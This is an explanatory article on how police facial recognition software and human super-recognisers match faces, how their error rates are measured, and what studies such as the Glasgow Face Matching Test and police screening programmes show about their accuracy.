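# Super-recognisers as a benchmark for police facial recognition: how to compare people and software fairly

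## What do people and software each do when police match a face?

Police match faces when they have an image of an unknown person and want to put a name to it. Software now does much of the comparing and people check its results, which some people do far better than others. Researchers call people who score far above average on tests of recognising or matching faces super-recognisers, though they have not agreed on a single cut-off. Some police forces deploy super-recognisers, and researchers have given them the same tests as facial recognition software. But people and software do different jobs in an ordinary investigation, so comparing their scores is not fair, even though a force might feel entitled to rely on software that beats the best human judges.

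### From camera image to suspect

Suppose a shop's security camera records a thief whom nobody recognises. An investigator picks the clearest frame as the probe, the image of the unknown person. A trained operator then searches the probe against a gallery, a database of known faces. According to *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a UK government guide, every force in England and Wales runs these searches, and together they run thousands a month. Their shared gallery, the Police National Database, holds custody photographs, which police take of people they arrest.

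The software compares the probe with the gallery and returns a candidate list of the most similar faces in ranked order. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, assumed lists of up to 200 candidates when it evaluated the software behind the Police National Database in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), but noted that real lists may be shorter.

A person now has to decide whether any of these faces is the thief's. Under the *Retrospective Facial Recognition* policy of London's Metropolitan Police, the operator must judge each candidate independently, however highly the software ranks it, and write down which features look alike in the two images, such as the hairline, a scar or the shape of an ear. The operator must also consider image quality, lighting and the time that passed between the two photographs. If the likeness still seems good, a report goes to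 the investigating officer with a standard warning that it "is NOT an expert facial comparison". The officer then has a lead, a name to check against other records and evidence. But the policy lets a constable consider whether the match gives reasonable grounds for suspicion, so an arrest can follow quickly.

A search can go wrong even when the software works as designed. If police have never arrested the thief, a gallery of custody photographs does not contain him, so every candidate is the wrong person, listed because he looks like the thief.

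Officers sometimes treat a candidate from a face search as the culprit. Robert Dillon's lawyers describe one case in the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026). A man had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. The local sheriff's office searched grainy surveillance images of him against a database that held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. Dillon, who lived over 300 miles away, appeared among the candidates. An officer then put Dillon's photograph in a lineup. A witness who had not seen the crime picked it out, and the officer obtained an arrest warrant. The force's written policy described search results as "strictly investigative leads". Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

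These are a plaintiff's allegations, but the lawyers' point about the lineup holds whoever wins. The software selected Dillon because he resembled the person police were looking for. Police normally choose the other photographs in a lineup for their resemblance to the person under suspicion, in this case Dillon, so he was likely to look the most like the person they were looking for. The witness's choice looked like independent confirmation but largely repeated the software's error. The complaint lists 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed false matches, and in more than half of them a witness picked the wrong person from a photo lineup.

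Courts have begun to rule on arrests that follow a face match. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for cheque fraud after such a match. The judge held that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

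### Three kinds of matching task

The thief's image passed through two different tasks on its way to the investigating officer, and police use a third elsewhere.

**One-to-one comparison**, or verification, means deciding whether two images show the same person. An airport gate does this when it checks a traveller against a passport photograph, and an operator does it when comparing one candidate with the probe.

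A gallery search checks whether the person in the probe appears anywhere in a database, and if so where. This is called one-to-many comparison, or identification. Some UK officers also run these searches from a phone, by photographing a person who cannot or will not give a name.

**Scanning a crowd against a watchlist.** Cameras film everyone who walks past, and software compares each face, as it appears, with a list of people police are seeking. Most passers-by are not on the list. The UK guide cites a 2023 test in which software had an 89% chance of recognising someone on a watchlist. With 10,000 images on the list, it wrongly flagged at most one in 6,000 people who were not on it.

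People can compare two images unaided, but they can search a gallery unaided only if it is small. The Metropolitan Police policy lists a manual check of a small image library as one step to consider before a facial recognition search. A person who looked at each image in the Florida database for one second would need about 445 days without sleep. An officer can watch a crowd for a handful of faces, but not for thousands at once. In a large search, people therefore usually make a series of one-to-one comparisons, on faces that software has already selected for looking alike.

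### How software scores a pair of faces

The software never compares photographs directly. It works in four steps:

1. It finds the face in the image and separates it from the background.
2. A neural network, a program whose settings developers have tuned on large numbers of face photographs, converts the face into a list of numbers called a template. The tuning pushes templates of the same person close together and templates of different people apart.
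3. It compares two templates and produces a similarity score, which is higher when the templates are more alike.
4. It checks the score against a threshold, the score above which it reports a match.

The third step is simple arithmetic. A common method, cosine similarity, scales each template so that the squares of its numbers add up to 1, then multiplies the two templates entry by entry and adds the products. Real templates contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. The templates (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, close to the maximum of 1, while (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) score 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

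Vendors often convert the software's result to their own scale, such as a percentage or a number up to 1,000. A score is a position on that product's scale, so 93% does not mean a 93% probability that the images show the same person, and 93 on another product may mean something quite different.

The police, or whoever else runs the system, choose the threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer wrong matches but misses more right ones. The National Physical Laboratory's evaluation tested this with a gallery of about 180,000 images. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches (99.9%) where that person was in the gallery. With a threshold of 0.9 on that product's scale, it did so in only 91.9% of those searches, but it returned nobody in the searches for people who were absent. The probes were mostly clear, well-posed photographs, which are much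 easier to match than a frame from a shop's ceiling camera.

A search needs a higher threshold than a one-to-one comparison to keep the same risk of a false match. Every extra face in the gallery is another chance of finding a lookalike.

### Why strangers' faces are hard for people

People can identify a face in two ways, and only the second resembles what software does. They may already know the face. An officer who has dealt with the thief before may name him at once from a poor image, without a gallery. Otherwise they must do unfamiliar face matching, which means deciding whether two images show the same person when they do not know that person.

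Most people are good at recognising familiar faces but overestimate their ability to match unfamiliar ones. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) describes an early experiment by Bruce and colleagues, who showed participants a target face and ten high-quality photographs and asked whether the target was among them. The photographs were taken only minutes apart, from the front and in similar light, yet participants got 30% of the trials wrong. Practice at work does not seem to help, since White had earlier found passport officers no more accurate than university students. In a field study by Kemp, Towell and Pike, cited in *Learning Faces*, supermarket staff failed more than half the time to notice that a customer's photo identification showed somebody else, although they knew they were in a study.

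The usual explanation for why people match familiar faces better than unfamiliar ones is that photographs of the same person vary. Light, angle, lens, expression and age sometimes change a face so much that two pictures of one stranger look less alike than pictures of two different strangers. Someone who knows the person has seen many of these versions and learned which differences to ignore, while someone who doesn't has only the two images and does something closer to comparing pictures.

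Several findings fit this account. *Upright and inverted unfamiliar face-matching tasks* reviews experiments by Megreya and Burton, who found that people who were good at matching strangers' faces were also good at matching them upside down, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.82. Skill with strangers' faces was barely related to skill with familiar ones, and they concluded that the two abilities differ in kind. *How robust is familiar face recognition?* notes that some people with brain injuries lose one ability and keep the other. In *Identity in the spotlight*, Searston and Carragher (2026) showed participants small circular fragments of a face and asked whether one fragment, from a separate photograph, belonged to the same person as the rest. Participants did better with faces they knew, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers scrambled the positions of the fragments. Psychologists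 still have much less theory about how people match strangers' faces than about how they recognise friends.

Software applies the same steps to everyone, so it has no familiar faces in this sense. It does have more chances to find a person who has several photographs in the gallery.

Three groups of people with more than ordinary skill or practice appear in research on police matching:

- **Super-recognisers** stand out for their ability, whether or not they have had any training. Some excel at remembering faces, some at matching unfamiliar ones, and a person may be better at one than the other.
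- **Facial examiners** are trained professionals who compare faces slowly and methodically, sometimes for court. Their training teaches them to work feature by feature and to distrust their overall impression.
- **Facial reviewers** make faster comparisons, often of the results that software returns. The reviewers whom White and colleagues tested were Australian passport officers with limited training, who checked candidate lists among many other duties.

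### Counting the errors

Comparing any of these people with software requires scoring both in the same way. The table below lists 20 invented image pairs, ten showing the same person and ten showing different people. Each pair has a similarity score between 0 and 1, and the threshold is 0.60.

| Same-person pairs: score | Result at 0.60 | Different-person pairs: score | Result at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
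| 0.95 | match | 0.68 | **match (wrong)** |
| 0.91 | match | 0.55 | no match |
| 0.88 | match | 0.47 | no match |
| 0.84 | match | 0.39 | no match |
| 0.79 | match | 0.33 | no match |
| 0.74 | match | 0.28 | no match |
| 0.70 | match | 0.22 | no match |
| 0.66 | match | 0.17 | no match |
| 0.52 | **no match (wrong)** | 0.12 | no match |
| 0.41 | **no match (wrong)** | 0.08 | no match |

The **false match rate** is the share of different-person pairs judged to be the same person, here 1 in 10, or 10%. The **miss rate** is the share of same-person pairs judged to be different people, here 2 in 10, or 20%. If the threshold drops to 0.50, the pair at 0.52 becomes a correct match and the pair at 0.55 becomes a wrong one. The miss rate falls to 10% and the false match rate rises to 20%, although the software is no better or worse at telling faces apart.

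Two further measures try to capture that underlying ability. **AUC**, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a random same-person pair scores higher than a random different-person pair, so calculating it requires no threshold. The table allows 10 × 10 = 100 comparisons between the two kinds of pair. The seven highest same-person scores are above all ten different-person scores, and the remaining three are above nine, eight and seven of them. The same-person pair therefore scores higher in 94 of the 100 comparisons, which gives an AUC of 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

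**Sensitivity**, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", starts from the two error rates at one threshold. It converts the share of same-person pairs correctly matched and the false match rate into positions on a bell curve, and subtracts the second from the first:

d' = z(1 − miss rate) − z(false match rate)

Here z is the number of standard deviations above or below the middle of the curve. At the 0.60 threshold, d' = z(0.80) − z(0.10) = 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. At 0.50, d' = z(0.90) − z(0.20) = 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12. The result is the same at both thresholds because d' separates skill from the tendency to answer "same" or "different", though it does so fully only when the scores for both kinds of pair follow bell curves of equal width. A judge who guesses has a d' of 0.

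People don't produce similarity scores, so researchers ask them for ratings. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026), 801 untrained volunteers rated pairs of faces on a seven-point scale, from absolutely certain that the two people were different to absolutely certain that they were the same. Each of the six gaps between the points can serve as a threshold. The more certain a volunteer needs to be before answering "same", the stricter the equivalent software setting. Researchers can then calculate all four measures for people as well as for software.

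The false match rate also makes it possible to compare products that score faces on different scales. Edakoth and colleagues did this with four commercial products. For each product, they used the same reference set of photographs to find the thresholds that gave false match rates of one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million, and they compared the products at those thresholds.

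Each error rate is a share of one kind of pair, either same-person or different-person, so neither rate depends on how common each kind is. But the number of innocent people who come up as matches rises with the number of different-person pairs. With a false match rate of 10%, the ten different-person pairs in the table produce one wrong match, and a thousand would produce about a hundred.

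## What does the Glasgow Face Matching Test measure?

Researchers most often use the Glasgow Face Matching Test (GFMT) to measure how frequently people make these errors. Burton, White and McNeill (2010) introduced it in *The Glasgow Face Matching Test* to measure only unfamiliar face matching, because most earlier face tests measured memory. A person taking the test sees two photographs of strangers side by side, with no time limit, and answers "same" or "different".

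### How the researchers built it

The researchers recruited 304 volunteers at a university, averaging about 23 years old, and photographed each of them in one session with several cameras. The test uses only full-face pictures with a neutral expression, taken from 90 cm away. Each pair combines a photo from a digital still camera with a frame from a video camera, taken about 15 minutes apart. They removed the background and clothing and converted the pictures to greyscale.

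The task is hard because the photos come from different cameras, which render the same face slightly differently. This difference is enough to mislead a viewer who does not know the face.

The full version has 168 pairs of photographs. In 84 pairs, both photographs show the same volunteer, and the other 84 show each of those volunteers beside a lookalike. To find the lookalikes, the researchers had people sort the photographs by similarity in a pilot study, then paired each volunteer with the most similar face in the database.

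The short version of the Glasgow Face Matching Test keeps the 20 same-person pairs and the 20 different-person pairs that caused the most errors among the first 300 people to take the full test. Its pairs were therefore chosen for how hard they are for people, which may differ from how hard they are for software.

Those first 300 people, aged 18 to 80, had answered advertisements in the local media. They averaged 89.9% on the full test, with scores from 62% to 100%. Their miss rate was 8% and their false match rate was 12%. Half of them got at least 13 of the 168 pairs wrong, and a quarter got at least 24 wrong, even though the photographs were clear and there was no time limit. Another 194 volunteers took the short version and averaged 81.3%.

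### Matching is not the same as memory

Burton and colleagues gave the 300 people three more tests to find out what kind of ability the GFMT measures. In a face memory test, people saw 20 faces for two seconds each, then had to recognise them among 40 faces photographed with the other camera. In the Matching Familiar Figures Test, they matched line drawings of common objects, each to the one identical drawing among six variants. The last test measured how many objects people could remember from a picture they had seen for five seconds.

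GFMT scores correlated most strongly with object matching, at 0.42 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). They correlated at 0.29 with face memory and only 0.05 with object memory. Burton and colleagues concluded that people treat strangers' faces much like any other visual object. This fits the finding that people who match strangers' faces well also match them well upside down. But a correlation of 0.42 means that the GFMT and the object-matching test share only about 18% of their variation (0.42 squared), so the GFMT is not just a test of spotting differences between pictures.

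The correlation between GFMT scores and face memory is probably stronger than 0.29. The 2010 memory test was so hard that people averaged 62%, where guessing gives 50%, and scores that depend so much on luck cannot correlate strongly with other measures. Stantic, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *The Oxford Face Matching Test*, gave 71 people the short GFMT and the Cambridge Face Memory Test, in which people learn six faces and then pick them out of groups of three. The correlation was 0.56 in one session and 0.39 two weeks later. An officer who is very good at remembering faces on patrol may still be average at comparing a camera frame with a custody photograph.

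### Passport officers scored no better than the public

In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) gave the short version of the GFMT to 30 officers at the Sydney Passport Office, who match faces for a living. The officers averaged 79.2%, slightly below the 81.3% of the 2010 volunteers, though a gap that small could be chance. Officers with longer service did no better than recent recruits.

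The officers saw each pair on a projector screen for only six seconds, while the volunteers worked at their own pace. The volunteers typically finished the 40 pairs in three to four minutes, or about five seconds a pair, so six seconds was enough for most people. The time limit may still have held back officers who would have spent longer on the hard pairs.

The researchers also tested officers on tasks closer to their daily work. In one, students walked up to the officers' desks, and a laptop showed a recent photograph of either the student or a lookalike. Officers wrongly accepted 14% of the lookalikes' photographs and wrongly rejected 6% of the genuine ones. The task was easier than a real passport check, because the photographs were only days old and each lookalike came from a pool of 17 students.

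In another task, 27 officers and 38 students compared new photographs with pictures at least two years old or with official identity photographs. Both groups did poorly, and together they failed to match 29% of the same-person pairs. The officers took much longer than the students but were more accurate only on same-person pairs that included an official identity photograph.

Twenty-eight officers took both the GFMT and the test with live students. Those who scored higher on the GFMT tended to accept fewer photographs of lookalikes (a correlation of 0.43). GFMT scores were not linked to accuracy on genuine photographs, probably because officers made so few errors on them. This is some evidence that the GFMT measures a skill that matters at a passport counter, but 28 people are too few to estimate the correlation precisely.

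Studies of other professions have found similar results. White, Guilbert and colleagues (2022), in *GFMT2*, cite a review of 29 studies that compared professionals with the public, in which half of the tests showed no difference in accuracy. They conclude that employers would gain more by selecting people who are already good at matching faces than by relying on current training.

### What police work adds

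Burton and colleagues made the photographs clear and consistent to imitate a good photo-identity check. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), a paper about recognising low-resolution faces, therefore treats the 89.9% average as the best accuracy people can achieve. That is a reasonable limit for an average untrained person, but some of the 300 volunteers got every pair right.

Police images are worse in several ways:

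- **Age gaps.** A custody photograph may be years old. *Individual differences in emotion regulation and face recognition* reports that people missed 8.8% of same-person pairs when the photographs were from the same day and 23.3% when they were months apart. An earlier study by Megreya and colleagues found an even larger rise, from 10% to 30%.
- **Angle, light and expression.** The Kent Face Matching Test varies all three. In *Facial Identification at a Virtual Reality Airport*, 30 people took both tests. Their false match rate was 28% on the GFMT and 41% on the Kent test, and their miss rate rose from 21% to 32%.
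- **Poor cameras and disguise.** The GFMT contains no distant, blurred or heavily compressed images, and nobody in its photographs was trying to avoid recognition.
- **Searching a list.** Each GFMT pair is a separate one-to-one comparison, whereas an operator with a candidate list must choose among several lookalikes or reject them all. The Berlin police used a test with this one-to-many format, which Ramon and Vowels (2026), in *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement*, describe as the only one built from authentic forensic material.

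Volunteers face no consequences for wrong answers, and false matches and missed matches lower the score equally. Suppose one person matches all 20 same-person pairs on the short version but also wrongly matches four of the 20 different-person pairs. Another makes no false matches but misses four same-person pairs. Both score 90%, but the first has a false match rate of 20% and the second has a rate of zero. In an investigation, the first person might send police to innocent people's doors, while the second would miss some good leads. The short version also has only 20 different-person pairs, far too few to measure the very low false match rates at which police run software.

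### When strong scorers bunch at the top

The short GFMT cannot distinguish between the best people, because a perfect score does not show how much harder the pairs could have been before they made mistakes. Stantic and colleagues gave it to 32 super-recognisers chosen for their scores on a difficult face memory test. Twelve made no mistakes and another 13 made only one, so 25 of the 32 scored 97.5% or 100%. The group averaged 96.3%, against 82.0% for ordinary people of similar age. The groups clearly differed, but the test gives almost no information about which super-recogniser is best. Software that also scored near 100% would have the same problem, because a tie at the top could hide a large difference in skill.

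The super-recognisers were further from a perfect score on the Oxford Face Matching Test, where the best of them scored 88%. Its designers used three face recognition programs to select pairs of widely varying difficulty. The *UNSW Face Test*, developed to find super-recognisers, is harder still. An ordinary group averaged 58.9%, and the highest score among 22,776 people who took it online was 93.3%.

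By 2022, when White and colleagues revised the GFMT, scores on the short version also seemed to have risen. Recent studies often reported averages just under 90%, compared with 81.3% in 2010. White and colleagues suggested that some participants had already seen the pairs, since researchers could download the test freely and many papers had printed examples. People may also take more care now that the difficulty of the task is better known.

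Not every group shows this rise, however. Three groups of ordinary people in the Stantic study averaged between 81% and 82%, almost exactly the 2010 figure, and the 30 people in the virtual airport study averaged about 75%. The public's average therefore depends a good deal on who takes the test, and any claim to beat the human average needs to specify which group's average is meant. The UNSW Face Lab in Sydney now asks people who want the original test or the new one to fill in a request form.

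### The 2022 revision

The new test, GFMT2, uses colour pictures from the same photographic sessions, arranged in new pairs. White and colleagues looked for lookalikes with an open-source face recognition program and then asked people to rate how similar the faces were. Each pair contains one standard full-face picture. The other picture differs in one of three ways: the head is turned, the face is moving or has an expression, or the person is standing two metres from the camera. Distance alters the apparent shape of a face and lowers the resolution.

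Differences in camera distance made matching hardest. In a trial of 300 pairs, 320 online volunteers missed 33% of same-person pairs when the distance differed, compared with 20% when the expression changed and 16% when the head was turned. Security cameras usually film people from more than two metres away.

The researchers selected pairs for the main version by checking how well each one predicted a person's score on all the others. They removed pairs that more than 85% of people got right and pairs whose difficulty changed noticeably when the same people retook the test a week later. They divided the remaining 80 into two equally hard forms of 40, each with an average score of 76.4%. A trainer can use one form before a course and the other afterwards, so that people cannot improve just by remembering the pairs. In 2019, Towler and colleagues assessed a course with short matched versions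 of the old test and found no improvement.

Two further versions have 40 pairs each. GFMT2-Low is for people who have trouble with faces, and GFMT2-High is for super-recognisers and skilled professionals. People in the trials averaged only 67.5% on the pairs in GFMT2-High.

| Version | Pairs | People tested | Average | Lowest to highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFMT, full (2010) | 168 | 300 | 89.9% | 62% to 100% |
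| GFMT, short (2010) | 40 | 194 | 81.3% | 51% to 100% |
| GFMT2, long form A | 150 | 182 | 74.4% | 46% to 92.7% |
| GFMT2, long form B | 150 | 189 | 75.4% | 46.7% to 95.3% |
| GFMT2, main version | 80 | 108 | 75.0% | 55% to 97.5% |

An average of 75% is halfway between guessing and perfection, which leaves room to distinguish people above and below it. The published norms come from paid online workers, and for the main version the researchers removed ten people who had scored below chance, which raised the lower end of the range. GFMT2 still uses same-day photographs of cooperative people, shown one pair at a time.

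### How precise is one person's score?

Suppose an officer gets 38 of the 40 pairs on a short test right, a score of 95%. With thousands of similar pairs the officer's accuracy might turn out to be higher or lower. The usual margin of error puts it at 95% plus or minus 6.8 points, which is no use here, since nobody can score 101.8%. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for shares close to 0% or 100%, avoids this:

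(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the score (0.95), n is the number of pairs (40), and z is 1.96 for a 95% confidence interval. The result is (0.998 ± 0.083) ÷ 1.096, which runs from about 84% to 99%. Longer tests narrow the interval, but slowly:

| Score | Share correct | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 38 of 40 | 95.0% | 83.5% to 98.6% |
| 76 of 80 | 95.0% | 87.8% to 98.0% |
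| 160 of 168 | 95.2% | 90.9% to 97.6% |

This uncertainty matters most when a police force tests many people and keeps the highest scorers. If 1,000 officers all had a true accuracy of 85%, about 49 of them would score 38 or more on a 40-pair test by luck. An officer with a true accuracy of 95% would score below 38 about one time in three. A force with that cut-off would recruit some ordinary officers and turn away some excellent ones, and the ranking of its recruits would mean very little.

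To see how much people's scores change, Stantic and colleagues gave them the short GFMT twice, two weeks apart, and found a correlation of 0.77 between the two sets of scores. White and colleagues found the same correlation for the main version of GFMT2 after a week. Both results are good for a test that takes a few minutes, but high scorers should still expect to score closer to the average on a retest. If scores are equally spread out on both occasions, a person who gets 95% on GFMT2, 20 points above average, would be expected to score about 90% the second time.

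Some published figures make the old short test look more reliable than this. *Measurement of individual differences in face-identity processing abilities in older adults* cites the 2010 paper for a reliability of 0.91. In the 2010 paper, that figure is the correlation between people's scores on the 40 hardest pairs and their scores on the full test, which includes those 40 pairs, so the same answers count towards both scores. The study of older adults found that the short test's internal consistency among its own participants was 0.71 for young adults and 0.63 for older ones. Balsdon, Summersby and colleagues (2018), in *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, do report an internal consistency of 0.91, so the figure may vary with the group.

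People's rankings also change with the test. In *Investigating the stability of individual differences in face recognition* (2025), participants took two face recognition tasks with the same structure and similar faces. About one person in six scored more than a standard deviation higher on one task than the other, which on the short GFMT would be about four pairs out of 40. People at the extremes were more consistent, so a police force can identify super-recognisers more reliably than it can rank everybody else.

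## Who counts as a super-recogniser, and how accurate are they?

The term "super-recogniser" comes from *Super-recognizers* (Russell, Duchaine and Nakayama, 2009), which tested four people who said they were far better than others at recognising faces. In one test, they named celebrities from photographs taken before the celebrities became famous. The other was a longer and harder version of the Cambridge Face Memory Test, with 102 questions. All four outscored every member of a comparison group on both tests. The paper concluded that the four were about as far above average with faces as people with lifelong face blindness are below it.

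The comparison group had only 25 members, according to a later review, *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification*. An ordinary person has a one in 26 chance of beating 25 others on one test, so the experiment showed that exceptional people exist but not how rare they are. Later researchers often drew the line at two standard deviations above the average, which about 2% of people exceed. *CCTV and the super-recognisers* (Davis, 2021) calls this threshold somewhat arbitrary. By that standard, 480 to 960 of the Metropolitan Police's 48,000 officers and staff would have been super-recognisers.

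### What the riot tallies count

Around 2011 the Metropolitan Police noticed that about 25 of those 48,000 people were naming a large share of the suspects in its security camera images. Davis's team at the University of Greenwich tested some of them that April. In August, riots across London left police with more than 200,000 hours of footage. Most of it was dark and filmed from above head height, and many rioters were disguised. Officers identified about 4,000 rioters, while a face recognition system identified one. Twenty of the officers Davis's team had tested named 600 rioters, and a single officer named 190.

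These tallies do not measure accuracy because they count only the names that officers put forward, not how many of those names were wrong or how many rioters officers looked at and failed to recognise. They cannot be used to calculate a false match rate or a miss rate, and an officer who guessed freely would have had a higher tally than a cautious one.

Many officers were also doing a different task from the software, because an officer who has arrested someone before is recognising a familiar face rather than matching a stranger's. Some officers in Davis's research said they had named the same well-known offender several times, or had relied on clothing, tattoos or the way someone walked.

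The software's single success is weak evidence of how well current products perform. It came from a 2011 system working on very poor images. Police software now uses neural networks, which began to transform face recognition in about 2014.

The Metropolitan Police later told the media that 73% of its super-recognisers' identifications led to criminal charges and 13% were errors, most of which police caught during the first review or the investigation. The remaining 14% led to no charge for other reasons, such as the person being a witness. The 13% covers only discovered errors, and it is a share of the names put forward, so it is not a false match rate. If officers put forward 100 names and 13 were wrong, their false match rate would be 1.3% if they had correctly rejected 1,000 other faces, but 0.013% if they had rejected 100,000. The force did not publish the number of rejected faces, and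 in 2018 the UK's Forensic Science Regulator wrote that the error rates of this kind of work were unknown.

### Testing the London officers

The force set up a full-time super-recogniser unit in 2015. That summer Robertson, Noyes and colleagues (2016), in *Face Recognition by Metropolitan Police Super-Recognisers*, tested four of its members, all men, in their shared office on a normal working day. The officers worked through three printed booklets with no time limit. Each test had its own comparison group:

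| Test | Task | Comparison group | Officers' average | Comparison average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasgow Face Matching Test, short | 40 pairs of strangers | 194 police trainees | 95.8% | 81.3% |
| Models Face Matching Test | 90 pairs of male models, with varied hair, light and cameras | 54 students | 90.3% | 73.6% |
| Pixelated Lookalike Test | 60 very coarse pairs, each a celebrity with himself or herself or with a professional lookalike | 30 students | 93% | 73% |

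The averages for the last test include only celebrities the person knew well, so they measure recognition of familiar faces. The officers also did better on the less familiar celebrities, scoring 80% against 67%.

These scores on the Glasgow test mean error rates of about 4% and 19%, the figures that the University of York's *Facing up to the facts* (2016) gave the press. The 4% is about seven mistakes in 160 answers, from four officers who each answered 40 questions. The 19% comes from the trainees whose scores set the test's published average in 2010. More recent groups have usually done better than those trainees.

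A larger study from the same year shows how much the choice of comparison group matters. Davis, Lander and colleagues, in *Investigating predictors of superior face recognition ability in police super-recognisers*, tested 36 London officers and staff who had each identified at least 15 suspects within 12 months. They compared them with ten civilians who had scored in the top 2% on the long Cambridge test and with 143 members of the public. On the short Glasgow test the groups made these errors:

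| Group | Miss rate | False match rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 police trainees | 20% | 17% |
| 143 members of the public | 11% | 11% |
| 36 police identifiers | 4% | 7% |
| 10 civilian super-recognisers | 6% | 4% |

Super-recognisers seem to avoid nearly three-quarters of the errors made by the 2010 trainees and about half of those made by these members of the public. Davis and colleagues suspected that their advert for a two-hour face recognition study had attracted people who were good at recognising faces. But more than 2,400 police staff in New South Wales later averaged 89.5% on the same test, almost the same as the members of the public, so 11% is probably the better estimate of the ordinary error rate today.

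Another of their tests was more like checking a candidate list, except that participants worked from memory. They saw a face for five seconds, then had to find it among ten faces or say that it was absent. In the half of trials where it was absent, the police identifiers still picked somebody 27% of the time and the public 40%.

Individual scores varied widely within the groups. On the four face tests combined, 32 of the 36 police identifiers beat the public's average, but only 11 did so by a statistically significant margin. On the Glasgow test alone, none could beat it significantly, because even a perfect score was too close to the public's average. One civilian who had scored 93% on the long Cambridge test did so badly on the Glasgow test that the researchers suspected a mistake and repeated it months later, but the second score was almost the same.

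### Screening a police force in New South Wales

The London unit chose its members partly by an unpublished memory test. *Selecting police super-recognisers* (Dunn, Towler and colleagues, 2023) documents a whole selection process, in which the New South Wales Police Force invited about 17,000 staff to take three online tests: the short Glasgow test, the long Cambridge test and the UNSW Face Test. About 1,650 finished all three.

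Under the researchers' strict rule, a person had to score at least 1.7 standard deviations above the published average on all three tests, and 15 people did. Under their looser rule, only a person's average across the tests had to reach that level, which added 39 people. Of these 54 people, 38 came to the laboratory for further tests, including 11 who had met the strict rule. A news release from UNSW, the university that ran the study, said the 38 had performed well above average on all three tests. But the looser rule did not require this, because two very strong results could make up for an ordinary one.

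The strict rule may also have required a perfect score on the Glasgow test. The published average is 81.3% with a standard deviation of 9.7 points, so the cutoff falls at 97.8%. A score of 39 out of 40 is 97.5%, which would fail unless the researchers rounded. If all pairs were equally hard, an officer with a true accuracy of 98% would get all 40 right only about 45% of the time. The strict rule therefore probably turned away some excellent people by chance.

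In the laboratory the 38 did clearly better than students, but they were far from perfect:

- **Candidate lists.** Participants looked for a target among eight faces, and the target was absent half the time. The 38 averaged 65.4% and the 11 strict selections 73.4%. Neither group differed reliably from forensic facial examiners.
- **Selfies and passport photographs.** According to UNSW, super-recognisers made 20% errors on average, and the best of them made 8%. The 38 were less accurate than the examiners on this test, while the 11 matched them.
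- **Short and long looks.** With two seconds to view each pair, the 38 had an AUC of 0.88 and beat the examiners. With 30 seconds they reached 0.94 and the examiners caught up.
- **Remembering where.** Participants memorised faces shown against different scenes. Super-recognisers recognised more of the faces than students did, but were no better at saying whether a face had appeared with the same scene (64% against 63%).

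An investigator who recognises a face from an earlier case usually needs to know which case it was, so the last result means that a recognition is less useful without records to check it against.

### Real footage and the Berlin police

In all these laboratory tests, researchers had chosen or made the pictures. In 2016 the cantonal police of Fribourg, Switzerland, asked for help with two unsolved robberies, which gave researchers access to real case material. Mayer and Ramon (2023), in *Improving forensic perpetrator identification with Super-Recognizers*, used four security camera recordings showing five perpetrators, two of whom had worked together. Participants could pause, rewind and zoom before choosing the closest match from a line-up of nine suspects. Police had already solved two of the cases, and in 2017 they arrested a man who admitted both robberies, so the researchers knew all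 the right answers.

The 73 super-recognisers did better than the 45 ordinary participants on all five perpetrators. Overall, participants identified one perpetrator less than 30% of the time and another almost 90% of the time. A random choice would be right 11% of the time. People with higher laboratory scores tended to identify more perpetrators, with correlations of about 0.4.

The study has three limits as evidence about police work. Five decisions per person are too few to judge any individual's accuracy. Participants also had to choose someone, so the experiment did not measure how often a super-recogniser would correctly reject a line-up of innocent people. Only a quarter of the participants were police officers.

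The Berlin study by Ramon and Vowels answered some of this with many more decisions, all made by officers. In April 2021 the force invited all 17,767 of its officers to take three laboratory tests online:

1. In a card-sorting test, officers sorted 40 photographs into piles, one for each person they thought they could see. The photographs showed only two people.
2. In a yearbook test, they matched school portraits to photographs of the same people about 25 years older.
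3. The third test was the long Cambridge Face Memory Test.

An officer qualified as a laboratory super-recogniser by scoring highly on at least two of the three tests. Fewer than 2,000 officers completed any one test. The researchers excluded 86 people who had done poorly on all three from the next stage, and others dropped out. The rest took beSure, a test that the Berlin police had developed from real case material. Its five subtests ranged from clear frontal photographs to uncontrolled images and video, and from single pairs to one-to-ten and larger comparisons. The wrong answers were faces that a face recognition program had mistaken for the target.

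Only 270 officers, 1.5% of those invited, finished all eight tests, and 68 of them met the laboratory criteria. The table gives their advantage over the other 202 as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations. The last column converts d into the chance that a random super-recogniser outscores a random officer from the other group (50% means no advantage). The conversion assumes both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width.

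| beSure subtest | Trials | Advantage (d) | Chance of outscoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 | 0.42 | 62% |
| 2 | 70 | 0.70 | 69% |
| 3 | 30 | 0.72 | 69% |
| 4 | 30 | 0.45 | 62% |
| 5 | 12 | 1.34 | 83% |

Super-recognisers did better on average on all five subtests, but on two of them an officer not classed as a super-recogniser would outscore one almost four times in ten. The advantage was largest on the hardest subtest. The estimate of that advantage is the least certain, because the subtest has only 12 trials and the researchers appear to have used one pooled standard deviation for all five.

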